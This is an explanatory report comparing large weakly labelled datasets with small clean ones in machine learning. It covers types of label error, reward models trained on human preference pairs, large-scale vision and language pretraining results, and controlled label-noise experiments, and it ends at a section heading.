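# Large weakly labelled datasets versus small clean ones: the record in machine learning and what it implies for human preference data

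## What are weak labels, clean labels and label noise?

Most machine-learning systems learn from examples paired with answers, called labels. A photograph may be labelled with the name of what it shows, a film review with a score for how favourable it is, and a pair of chatbot replies with the one a person preferred. Careful labelling is expensive, so developers have to choose between a small set of carefully labelled examples and a far larger set with cheaper labels that are sometimes wrong. In image recognition and language processing, the larger set has often produced better results. In 2018, for instance, Facebook researchers trained image classifiers on billions of Instagram photographs using only the users' hashtags as labels. Companies that train chatbots on human preferences now face the same choice, and whether they should also favour quantity depends largely on what kinds of mistakes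 the labels contain.

### Training labels and test labels

All these cases use supervised learning. A learning algorithm takes a training set, a list of inputs with their labels, and adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses the example of photographs labelled "cat" or "dog". The builders then measure the model on a test set, a list of labelled inputs not used in training. Test accuracy is the share of those inputs for which the model's output matches the label.

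A model can agree with a label and still be wrong. Diochnos therefore distinguishes risk, which is how often a model errs against the truth, from the disagreement rate, which is how often it departs from labels that may themselves be wrong. Suppose the people who labelled a test set (the annotators) were careless and got one photograph in ten wrong. A model that is right about every photograph would score 90%, which is a minor problem. Now suppose the same annotators labelled both the training set and the test set, and took any dog standing in snow for a wolf. A model that has copied their mistake would score 100%, higher than a model that correctly recognises the dogs.

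A claim that a model "tolerates" wrong training labels is meaningful only if we know the right answers for the test inputs. The test set can be small because it is used only to measure accuracy. Ten thousand checked examples are enough to estimate an accuracy of around 80% to within a percentage point.

Even famous test sets fall short of this standard. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten of them for label errors. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels clashed with a trained model's predictions, and five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, reviewed each flagged example (or a sample, in the two largest sets). A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. Error rates averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for a set of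 handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of doodles. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories that has long been the standard benchmark for image classifiers, nearly 6% of the 50,000 validation images were mislabelled. When experts also checked images the algorithm had not flagged, the ImageNet estimate rose to about 20%, although more than half of the additional cases were pictures that showed two categories.

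The label errors had a pattern that larger models reproduced. On the ImageNet images whose labels the workers agreed to correct, NASNet, a large network, ranked first of 34 models by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. The reversal is probably somewhat overstated, because images were flagged using a ResNet-50's predictions and entered this subset only if the workers accepted the label it proposed, which must favour networks of the same family. The subset also made up only 2.9% of the usable images, so the ranking on the whole set hardly changed. Still, Northcutt and colleagues calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the subset's share reached 9%. They advise prioritising the quality of test labels, even if the budget then covers only poorer training labels.

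### Weak labels and clean labels

A weak label is one that somebody gets with little effort, as a by-product of something else or by applying a rule. A clean label is one that somebody has checked carefully enough for others to treat it as correct.

The hashtag #jaguar under a photograph is a weak label because the person who posted it may have meant the animal, the car or a football team. A clean label would come from someone who checks the picture against the category's definition. In text, a laughing emoji at the end of a message can serve as a weak label for positive sentiment, though it may also mark sarcastic messages as positive. Trained readers who rate the sentiment of each sentence would provide clean labels. For preferences, an upvote on a forum answer is weak evidence that the answer is better than its neighbours, since it may have received the vote only because it was posted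 earlier. A clean label would come from an expert who reads two answers side by side, checks their claims and records which is better.

Researchers have built datasets from weak labels. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Cordeiro and Carneiro, 2020) describes Clothing1M, a set of a million product pictures from shopping sites in 14 categories, with labels taken from the text that sellers wrote around the pictures. It also lists a set of about 310,000 food photographs in which an estimated 20% of the labels are wrong.

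Label noise is the difference between the labels in a dataset and the correct ones, and the noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites noise rates from 8.0% to 38.5% in real datasets. "Weak" describes where a label came from, which doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Most hashtags are accurate enough, and most experiments treat ImageNet's labels as clean despite the errors above.

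### Three kinds of error

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs, 500 of dogs and 500 of wolves, and 100 of the labels are wrong. The noise rate is 10%, but the errors could have arisen in at least three quite different ways.

Random error is a wrong label whose occurrence does not depend on the content of the example, as when tired annotators mislabel one photograph in ten regardless of what it shows. Frénay and Verleysen (2014), in *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, model it by giving every label the same probability of being wrong. If there are more than two classes, each of the wrong classes is equally likely to be chosen. Experimenters like this kind of noise because they can add any amount of it to a clean dataset. Cordeiro and Carneiro think it unlikely to resemble the noise in real data.

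In the second history, the annotators labelled one wolf in five a dog but never labelled a dog a wolf. All 100 errors fall on wolves, but which wolves are mislabelled is random. This is class-dependent error, whose probability depends on the true class and not on the particular example. Frénay and Verleysen give the example of a medical study that compares patients who have a disease with healthy controls. The reliable test is a biopsy, which is too invasive to perform on healthy people, so the controls get a less reliable test and their labels are wrong more often.

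In the third history, the annotators called a dog a wolf whenever it stood in snow, as 100 of the 500 dogs did. Because the snow shows which labels are wrong, this error is systematic, meaning that we can predict it from the content of the example and that most annotators make it in the same direction. A model can learn the same error because the snow is visible in the input.

Frénay and Verleysen define the first two categories the same way, but their third includes every error whose probability depends on content, which is broader than systematic error as defined here. For example, annotators may have to guess the label of a blurred photograph. This raises the error rate on such photographs, but the guesses go in both directions, so two annotators disagree about half the time, whereas two annotators with the snow habit agree every time. Checking whether annotators agree, the usual test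 of label quality, therefore detects the guessing but misses the shared habit. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, a 2025 paper on finding wrong labels, makes a related distinction between crowd workers' random slips, which are "probably easy to fix", and their errors on examples that are hard for people, which depend on content and look harder to repair.

In everyday use, "noise" covers both random and systematic errors. Some authors reserve the word for errors that are not systematic, and Frénay and Verleysen quote one such definition before adopting a wider one. The ambiguity matters because a sentence like "neural networks are robust to label noise" can be true of random slips and false of systematic errors, such as labelling dogs in snow as wolves. It also matters when comparing large weak datasets with small clean ones, because more examples from the same annotators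 dilute random slips but repeat systematic errors. Weak labels are especially prone to systematic errors because a rule makes the same mistake whenever the same situation arises. For example, a program that marks any review containing "great" as favourable will always mislabel "a great disappointment". Diochnos warns that such cheap labelling mechanisms can be both noisy and systematically biased.

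### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Large models seldom learn from only one dataset. Pretraining is a first round of training on a large general dataset, and fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for the task at hand. An image network might first learn to predict hashtags and then train on a few thousand photographs of skin lesions with checked labels. Language models learn to predict the next word during pretraining, so people don't need to label the text, because the next word is the label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how chatbot developers then fine-tune the model on high-quality demonstrations of how to respond, and afterwards train it on human preferences.

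The order of training affects how much harm a wrong label can do. If a network learns from hashtags that use "jaguar" for both the animal and the car, it still has to tell fur from bodywork to predict the other tags on those pictures. A modest number of clean labels can then teach it which is which. No later training stage corrects errors in the fine-tuning set unless the developers add one.

### Preference pairs and reward models

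A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label saying which response is preferred. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on several language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The person preferred the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. Here the preferred response is also the correct one, but Lambert (2025) stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response need only be better than the other, so both may be wrong or both right.

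Developers collect such judgments from paid annotators and from ordinary users. Paid annotators compare two responses, sometimes on a scale. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which training reduced to a choice of one response or the other. Ordinary users click a thumbs up or down under a single response, which is a weak label in the sense above. Paid comparisons are harder to classify. Annotators make them deliberately rather than as a by-product of something else, but a hurried annotator doesn't check much, and whether these labels count as clean is disputed. The standard for a correct label is also less firm than with dogs and wolves, because reasonable people can disagree about which response is better. An error in a preference label is therefore an error relative to a chosen standard, such as what a well-informed person would decide after checking.

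A reward model is trained on preference pairs to score responses. Liu and colleagues write that developers usually build one by taking a pretrained language model, replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number, and training it on the pairs. The preference labels therefore serve as the fine-tuning set. Developers then use the reward model's scores to train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

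The link between scores and labels is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so roughly 73 of 100 people who compare the two should pick A. Only the difference counts, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same result. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. The training algorithm looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. From 73 votes for A and 27 for B, it recovers a difference of about 1.

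The model therefore allows for disagreement. The 27 dissenting votes do no harm, and the algorithm needs them to estimate how far apart the two responses are. But the formula covers only one kind of mistake, a stray vote that becomes rarer as the difference grows, and under it the better response always gets the majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the related assumptions: one score captures everything people care about, preferences are never circular, and no annotator's personal leanings affect the result. Real data often violate these assumptions.

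A reward model learns the wrong preference when most labellers are wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions labellers who reward a confident tone even when the answer is false. If 73 out of 100 do that, the algorithm scores the false answer one point above the true one and fits the labels very well. Testing may not reveal the error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which treats the score as a proxy rather than a measurement, recommends judging a reward model partly by how well it predicts comparisons left out of the training set. That is sound practice, but if the same labellers made those comparisons, the test will contain the same error.

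Image and language models have learned a great deal from labels that were often wrong. What conditions made that possible, and do they hold when the labels are people's preferences?

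## What did very large weakly labelled datasets achieve in vision and language?

The case for larger datasets began with text. Around 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research wanted to improve a grammar checker, and had to choose between designing a better algorithm and training an existing one on more text. Their test task was to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than", when the original word was hidden. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) point out that labels for this task are free, because in well-edited text the original word is the correct answer.

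Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the task before. They trained four simple algorithms on larger and larger portions of it and tested them on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, which they had kept out of the training text. For all four, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the text grew tenfold, and it was still rising at a billion words. At the time, researchers usually compared algorithms after training them on a million words or fewer. They suggested that the field should reconsider how it divided its money between developing algorithms and collecting text.

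The labels in that experiment were correct as well as easy to obtain, so its result doesn't show that noisy data works. Banko and Brill also tried labels that were easy to obtain but sometimes wrong, and these helped much less. They trained ten classifiers on different samples drawn from a million correctly labelled words, had them label the rest of the corpus, and kept only the cases on which all ten agreed. On test data, unanimous choices were right 87% of the time. For "among" and "between", accuracy was 81.8% with the million words alone, rose to 83.4% with machine labels from ten million more words, then fell to 82.5% with five hundred million. A billion correctly labelled words gave 90.2%. When Banko and Brill accepted every machine label without requiring agreement, accuracy at five hundred million words fell to 53.2%, little better than chance. They suspected that the sentences on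 which the classifiers agreed were a biased sample, and that this bias eventually outweighed the benefit of more data.

Eight years later, three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), made the broader argument in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They held that problems like understanding language have no neat formula, so the practical course is to learn from the large, messy record people leave when they do such tasks themselves. Their examples of success were translation and speech recognition. They also discussed a corpus of a trillion words from unfiltered web pages, which was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences and lacked the hand-corrected grammatical tags of older, far smaller collections. They argued that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. The article is an essay with examples but no controlled comparison, and the researchers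 mostly describe errors in the text itself and say little about what happens when the answers are wrong.

### Emojis as labels

*Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations for detecting sentiment* (Felbo, Mislove and colleagues, 2017) introduced DeepMoji, a network trained with emojis as noisy labels. The researchers started with 56.6 billion tweets and kept 1.2 billion English ones that contained at least one of 64 common emojis. They then removed the emojis and trained the network to predict which one each tweet had contained.

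An emoji is a poor label for emotion, because people add a smile to soften a complaint and several emojis would suit most sentences. The largest network guessed the right emoji only 17.0% of the time, compared with 1.6% by chance. But Felbo and colleagues used emoji prediction only to pretrain the network. They then fine-tuned it on eight small hand-labelled datasets for sentiment, emotion and sarcasm, which had between 250 and 7,155 training examples each.

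On one set of tweets labelled positive or negative, the same network reached 62% accuracy without pretraining and 88% with it. On a set of YouTube comments, pretraining raised accuracy from 75% to 93%. The pretrained network also beat the best earlier method on all eight datasets. Sarcasm detection improved least. On a set of debate-forum posts, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.69 on a 0-to-1 scale that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

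These gains are somewhat less impressive than they look. A network with 22 million parameters is unlikely to learn much from 250 or 1,000 sentences, so the version without pretraining was a weak baseline. The stronger baseline on the sentiment datasets, which scored 82% on the tweets, had itself learned from weak labels, in this case happy and sad emoticons. Felbo and colleagues had to rebuild it as a single network because the original combined several and relied on private data. DeepMoji is therefore good evidence that varied weak labels beat crude ones, and that weak labels help when clean ones are scarce, but nobody had a hundred thousand carefully labelled tweets on which to train a model for comparison.

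The fine-tuning method also made a surprising difference. When Felbo and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers of the network at once on the small clean dataset, it did worse than the previous best method on three of the eight datasets. Fine-tuning only the final layer, or one layer at a time, worked much better. Training on a few hundred clean examples can evidently damage what a network has learned from a billion weakly labelled ones.

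### Three hundred million images at Google

In the mid-2010s, computer vision developers routinely pretrained a network on ImageNet's 1.2 million hand-labelled photographs, then fine-tuned it on their own task. Some researchers also tried training on images straight from the web. In 2016 Jonathan Krause and colleagues used unchecked web images to train classifiers for bird species, aircraft models and dog breeds. They reached 92.3% accuracy on a standard test of 200 bird species without using the labelled training photographs that came with it. But ImageNet was still the default for general-purpose pretraining.

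In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) asked what would happen with hundreds of times more images. Google already had JFT-300M, an internal set of 300 million images related to the data behind its image search. An algorithm had assigned the labels using the text on web pages, the links between pages and user behaviour. It kept 375 million of more than a billion image-label pairs, in 18,291 categories. About 20% of the labels it kept were still wrong, and some errors were systematic, such as confusing tortoises with tortoiseshell glasses.

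Sun and colleagues pretrained a network on JFT-300M for two months on 50 graphics processors, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet's clean training set. It classified 79.2% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 77.5% for the same network trained only on ImageNet. On COCO, a standard test of finding objects in photographs and drawing boxes around them, a network pretrained on JFT-300M scored 36.7 out of 100, and one pretrained on ImageNet scored 34.3. Pretraining on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet also raised scores for marking the exact outline of objects from 73.6 to 75.3, and for locating the joints of human bodies from 62.4 to 64.8.

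A rise of 1.7 points on ImageNet is small for 250 times as many images. Sun and colleagues repeated the pretraining on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images and found that performance grew with the logarithm of the dataset's size, as Banko and Brill had seen with text. Each further gain of the same size therefore requires several times as many images as the last. They believed their figures understated the benefit, because they had time for only four passes over the data and had taken most of their training settings from ImageNet work. Larger networks also gained more from the extra images than smaller ones.

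Overlap was a worry because a collection of 300 million web images is bound to include some of the test images. Sun and colleagues found near-duplicates of 5,536 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Removing them left accuracy practically unchanged, at 79.3%.

Clean data could help at the start of training as well as at the end. When Sun and colleagues trained on ImageNet before JFT-300M, instead of on JFT-300M alone, the COCO detection score rose from 36.7 to 37.4 and the segmentation score from 75.3 to 76.5, though the score for locating body joints fell slightly.

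### Billions of hashtags

JFT-300M's labels had gone through a proprietary cleaning process, and researchers at Facebook wanted to know whether they could skip that step. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) used a simple procedure. They picked a list of hashtags, downloaded public Instagram images that carried at least one of them, and merged tags with the same meaning, such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos. They discarded all other tags and trained a network to predict the ones that remained.

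There were three lists of hashtags. The shortest had about 1,500 tags, chosen to match ImageNet's thousand categories, and covered 940 million Instagram images. The longest had about 17,000 tags for nouns in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and covered up to 3.5 billion images. The third had the 8,500 most frequent tags from the longest list. Training one network on all 3.5 billion images took about 22 days on 336 graphics processors.

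After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the best network reached 85.4% accuracy, the highest reported at the time. The same kind of network trained on ImageNet alone reached 79.8%. The best network was the largest in the study and had been trained on the 940 million images with matched hashtags, while the 3.5 billion images were used to train a smaller network. Each increase in network size improved accuracy when Instagram data was used, but without it larger networks did no better than about 79.6%.

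Errors in ImageNet's labels probably made the gain from pretraining on weakly labelled images look larger than it was. Mahajan and colleagues showed the networks' apparent mistakes to five people and counted a prediction as correct if at least four accepted it. On that measure, a network pretrained on the 3.5 billion images scored 90.4% and one trained on ImageNet alone scored 87.5%. That gap of 2.9 points is well below the gap of at least 4.6 points measured with the original labels for networks of that size.

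In a stricter test of what the network had learned from the hashtags, Mahajan and colleagues left the pretrained network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top of it with clean labels. They varied the number of Instagram images from 3.5 million to 3.5 billion. Up to a billion images, each tenfold increase added about the same number of points of accuracy. The accuracy curve flattened between 1 billion and 3.5 billion, even on tests where scores were far from their ceiling. Two different random samples of a billion images gave results within 0.1 points of each other, so chance in the choice of images had almost no effect.

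The study also found that the choice of hashtags could matter more than the number of images. When the target was ImageNet's thousand categories, a network trained on hashtags matched to those categories beat one trained on twice as many images with a longer, general list. The general list edged ahead, by 83.6% to 83.3%, only with nearly four times as many images. On a version of ImageNet with 9,000 categories, the network trained on the general list was about seven points better than the one trained on the matched tags. Mahajan and colleagues concluded that choosing the right labels may be much more fruitful than adding further images. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision*, a later survey by Emam, Kondrich and colleagues (2021), reported that the matched subset beat the entire Instagram dataset, which is a stronger claim than the published numbers support.

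A few hashtags account for a huge share of Instagram posts, so a network shown images in their natural proportions trains mostly on those few. Mahajan and colleagues showed the network rare tags more often and common tags less often, which improved accuracy by 5 to 6 points. This gain from resampling the same billion images was about as large as the whole benefit of Instagram pretraining over ImageNet training.

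Some hashtags were also better labels than others. Mahajan and colleagues expected a tag like #eiffeltower to be easier to predict than one like #party, because parties don't look alike. Across 5,730 hashtags, the network did tend to do better on words for concrete things, though the correlation was moderate, at 0.43. Accuracy improved on more than 80% of ImageNet's categories, with a fifth of them gaining at least ten points, and stayed the same or fell on the others.

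The clearest failure was in locating things. Instagram pretraining raised the COCO object-detection score from 43.7 to 45.2, but most of the gain came from naming objects correctly and little from locating them precisely. With the smallest network, the extra data gave small gains or losses. In a test of locating points on the human body, pretraining on a billion Instagram images scored 65.3, against 67.0 for pretraining on ImageNet. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that training on hashtags may improve classification at the expense of location. This makes sense, since the hashtag #dog doesn't show where in the photograph the dog is. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because Google's labels gave no positions either and its scores for locating body points went up. The two teams used different networks and detection systems, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

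### Captions and transcripts

The web has billions of images with some text attached, and a caption is a whole phrase, whereas a hashtag is one word from a fixed list. In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP and Google's ALIGN used this text as labels, learning to match images with their captions. A user can then classify a new image by writing a short description of each category and having the model pick the one that fits best. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has had no training examples for the task.

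According to *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (Singh, Gustafson and colleagues, 2022), CLIP was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, and ALIGN on a billion images with their alt text, the description a web page supplies for readers who can't see the picture. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet and ALIGN 76.4%, both zero-shot, meaning without fine-tuning on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Singh and colleagues, at Meta (formerly Facebook), repeated the hashtag experiment with 3.6 billion images and about 27,000 merged tags, and their best zero-shot result was 75.3%. Three quite different collections of weak labels therefore gave nearly the same accuracy. Singh and colleagues warn against reading much into the small differences, since the systems also differ in their networks and training. They add that CLIP's much smaller dataset appears to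 have been more carefully selected.

Speech followed the same pattern. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet, many of them imperfect. OpenAI reported that on standard tests it was competitive with systems trained on carefully transcribed speech, even though it had not been fine-tuned for those tests. Of the cases in this report, Whisper and the caption models come closest to succeeding with weak data alone.

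Weak labels carry systematic biases as well as random errors. Singh and colleagues found that their hashtag-prediction network associated photographs of men with #football and photographs of women with #makeup and #bikini. In some tests it also associated photographs of Black people with #mugshot, but this result was harder to interpret because the test collection contained many police photographs, disproportionately of Black people. The team decided not to release the part of the network that predicts hashtags, but released the rest for others to fine-tune on their own labels.

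### The part that clean labels played

Almost every main figure above comes from a network that had also trained on clean labels. DeepMoji's 88% depended on a final stage of training on a thousand hand-labelled tweets, and the 79.2% and 85.4% on ImageNet both depended on 1.2 million hand-labelled photographs. The linear classifier also used all of ImageNet's training labels. The test sets were hand-labelled too. Vision studies therefore usually compared training on a small clean dataset alone with training on a large weakly labelled dataset and then on the same small clean one.

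In 2022, Singh and colleagues' best zero-shot network, which had learned ImageNet's categories only through hashtags, reached 75.3% accuracy. Without an adjustment that uses the test images, though not their labels, to even out how often the network predicts each category, it reached 65.1%. The same network reached 87.8% after fine-tuning on ImageNet's clean labels. The clean stage therefore added at least twelve points, even after training on 3.6 billion weakly labelled images.

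The weakly labelled data mattered most when clean labels were few. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their network on 1%, 10% and all of ImageNet's training set and compared the results with those of SEER, a network of the same design that an earlier team had pretrained on a billion Instagram images without using the hashtags. Such training is self-supervised, meaning the network learns from tasks built from the images themselves, such as recognising that two altered crops come from one photograph.

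| Pretraining | 1% of clean labels | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEER: 1 billion images, no labels | 57.5% | 76.7% | 83.8% |
| Singh and colleagues: 3.6 billion images, hashtags | 79.2% | 84.1% | 87.9% |
| The same, with hashtags matched to ImageNet's categories before fine-tuning | 82.0% | 84.5% | 87.8% |

With 1% of ImageNet, about 13 photographs per category, adding hashtagged images raised accuracy by more than 20 points, compared with about four points with the full set. Some of the gain must come from having more images, and the comparison doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the labels. Still, the version with matched hashtags reached 82.0% with 13 clean photographs per category, while the 2018 network trained on all of ImageNet and nothing else reached 79.8%.

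The full ImageNet collection is both large and clean, with about 14 million hand-labelled images in 22,000 categories, far more than the thousand-category version that most tests use. Singh and colleagues list results for one network design pretrained on either this collection or 3.6 billion hashtagged images, then fine-tuned on the thousand-category version at the same image resolution. Accuracy was 84.2% with the hand-labelled images and 85.3% with the hashtagged ones, a gain of 1.1 points from roughly 250 times as many images, without paying for labels. The training recipes differed, so the comparison is rough, but it is more direct than the better-known ones.

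Quantity made up for quality in a similar way between two weak datasets. With another network design, Google's 300 million filtered images (JFT-300M) and Meta's 3.6 billion hashtagged ones both led to 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues tentatively conclude that the two datasets provide the same amount of useful signal, which would make one of Google's labels worth about twelve hashtags. They classify JFT-300M as hand-curated because a later paper on its successor mentions semi-automatic annotation. But Sun and colleagues described the 2017 labels as the output of an algorithm, so they count as weak labels by the definition used here, though they are cleaner than hashtags.

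Better training methods could also substitute for weak data. In 2022, Singh and colleagues' table included a network trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, with a reported accuracy of 85.5%. This matched the record that had required 940 million Instagram images four years earlier. Networks with weak pretraining were still more accurate, reaching 88.6% with hashtags and 90.5% with a three-billion-image version of Google's dataset, but a good part of the 2018 gap was due to training methods.

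Emam and colleagues argue for hand labelling in their survey, though most of them worked at Scale AI, a company that sells labelled data. Their best evidence concerns tasks unlike the one used for pretraining. They cite Kaiming He and colleagues, who found that an object detector trained from scratch on COCO caught up with one pretrained on ImageNet if it trained for long enough. Pretraining gave a clear advantage only when less than 10% of COCO was available. The pretraining labels in that experiment were clean, so it bears on the two-stage recipe in general more than on label errors. The finding fits the results above, where pretraining on whole-image labels helped networks more with naming objects than with locating them.

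### Filtering and self-supervised rivals

Better selection of image-text pairs has contributed a good deal to the largest gains in training on captions since 2022. The DataComp project, launched in 2023 by a group of universities and companies, gave every participant the same 12.8 billion pairs from the web and the same training method, so that only the selection could vary. The best selection discarded nearly nine in ten pairs and kept 1.4 billion. A network trained on them reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet without fine-tuning, 3.7 points more than OpenAI's CLIP network of the same design trained with the same amount of computation.

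Clean data is now also used to filter weakly labelled data. Researchers at Apple and the University of Washington trained networks solely to decide which web pairs to keep. They reported in 2023 that a network with a high ImageNet score could be a worse filter than a lower-scoring one trained on a small amount of high-quality data. The clean examples determine which of several billion weakly labelled pairs a later network sees, although that network is not trained on the clean examples themselves.

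Singh and colleagues had warned that their lead over self-supervised training might not survive if others scaled that approach up, and much of it has gone. In August 2025 Meta released DINOv3, a self-supervised network with about seven billion parameters, trained on 1.7 billion images selected from about 17 billion Instagram posts. In Meta's own tests it was slightly worse than the best caption-trained networks at classifying ImageNet photographs but better at tasks that require a judgment about every part of the image, such as outlining objects. Hashtag training was weak at locating objects in 2018, and caption training has much the same limitation. Google's SigLIP 2, released in February 2025, combines the approaches by adding self-supervised objectives to training on billions of captioned images.

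## How much accuracy did wrong labels cost in controlled experiments?

Nobody knows how many of the Instagram hashtags were wrong, or how well the same networks would have done if every tag had been right. To measure how much wrong labels reduce accuracy, researchers start with a dataset whose labels they trust, add a known number of wrong labels, train a network on the result and test it on correct labels.

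### Replacing correct labels and adding wrong ones

The obvious way to measure the effect of wrong labels is to overwrite some of the correct ones. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) did this with CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The most extreme version replaced all the labels with random ones, so a network could match them only by memorising the label of each picture. A fairly small network with 1.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) matched all 50,000. It scored 9.78% on new photographs, no better than guessing, compared with 85.75% when trained on the true labels. A larger network matched 95.2% of a million random labels on ImageNet.

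Zhang and colleagues randomised part of the CIFAR-10 labels, and their networks learned to reproduce every label in the training set, including the wrong ones. Accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels grew.

Overwriting a label also removes a correct one, though, so this method combines the harm from wrong labels with the harm from having fewer correct ones. If an experimenter makes 80% of 50,000 labels wrong, only 10,000 correct ones remain, and a network would do worse with 10,000 examples even if all were clean. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, separated the two effects by keeping every clean example and adding noisy ones. Their design is closer to the choice a developer faces when cheap labels are plentiful.

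On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network still reached about 91% accuracy when trained with 100 randomly labelled examples for every clean one. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all the labels had been random. With 10 random labels per clean one, a deep network classified over 85% of CIFAR-10's test photographs correctly. On ImageNet, with 5 random labels per clean one, the correct category was among a network's top five predictions over 70% of the time.

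The wrong labels still reduced accuracy. Good networks get about 99% of MNIST right when trained on clean labels, so 91% means roughly ten times as many mistakes. Rolnick and colleagues note that clean labels always beat the same number of noisy ones. The choice of network also mattered a lot, and the simplest one they tried fell to about 40% on MNIST with 100 noisy labels for every clean one.

Rolnick and colleagues made the noisy examples by reusing the clean pictures, so each picture appeared once with its correct label and many more times with random labels. A network can't memorise contradictory labels for one picture, which might have made the task easier than learning from real noisy data. To check this, they trained on 2,500 clean MNIST digits plus other digits with noisy labels, and the results were nearly identical. But MNIST has only 60,000 training digits, so this check can't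 have gone beyond about 23 noisy labels per clean one.

The number of clean examples a network needed rose with the ratio of noisy labels to clean ones. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 noisy labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Accuracy was poor below these thresholds, and extra data added little well above them. Raising the noise ratio fivefold therefore required five times as many clean labels, but about 23 times as many training examples in total (510,000 instead of 22,000). The increase in the total is what matters to someone collecting cheap labels at a fixed noise rate, because they can't collect the clean ones separately.

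Rolnick and colleagues attribute this tolerance to averaging. The training algorithm calculates how each label in a batch would change the network, then applies the average change. The changes from random labels largely cancel, while those from the slight surplus of correct labels add up. In their tests, larger batches gave better accuracy under heavy noise, and when they mathematically simulated an infinitely large batch, adding noise no longer reduced accuracy.

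### Errors that favour one wrong class

Real mistakes are rarely spread evenly over all the wrong answers, so Rolnick and colleagues ran a second MNIST test, again with 20 noisy labels per clean one. They started with evenly spread noise, where about 3 labels in 21 were correct and each wrong digit accounted for 2 in 21. They then made one wrong digit per class more common, in steps, until it was as common as the correct one.

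When the wrong labels favoured one digit, accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise until that wrong label was nearly as common as the right one, because accuracy depends on which label is most common. It made little difference whether the favoured digit was one that networks easily confuse with the right one, one they rarely confuse with it, or one picked at random.

The errors in this test were class-dependent, meaning they depended on which digit an image showed and not on how it was drawn. A clearly drawn 7 was as likely to be labelled 1 as a 7 drawn as a single slanted stroke. If annotators had instead made a systematic error, such as labelling every slanted 7 as a 1, the correct label could still have been the most common one for 7s overall but would never have appeared on slanted 7s. Rolnick and colleagues did not test that case, and they state that they assume the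 noise comes from a random process, with nobody trying to mislead the network.

### Replacing hashtags at random

Mahajan and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by replacing a share of the hashtags on a billion Instagram images with others drawn at random, picking common tags more often than rare ones. They pretrained a network on these images and then trained only a linear classifier on top, because full fine-tuning might have hidden damage done in pretraining. Replacing 10% of the hashtags lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two. Mahajan and colleagues concluded that label noise may be a limited problem for networks trained on billions of images.

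They also tested a third, higher noise level, but they show the result only in a bar chart and give no number in the text or supplement. Emam and colleagues report in their survey that replacing 50% of the hashtags reduced accuracy by 7.31% to 14.29%, depending on the number of ImageNet categories in the test. These figures are second-hand and are probably percentage points, though the survey doesn't make this clear. If they are right, accuracy falls faster as more tags are replaced. Replacing the first quarter of the tags lowered it by about two points, and replacing the second quarter lowered it by at least five more. The reassuring conclusion would then hold for modest amounts of added noise but fail well before half the tags were wrong.

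The experiment also measures only the cost of additional errors, because the baseline network was trained on the original hashtags, which already contained an unknown number of wrong and missing tags. The added errors were random, so the test can't show what happens when users regularly misuse a tag in the same way.

### When networks memorise wrong labels

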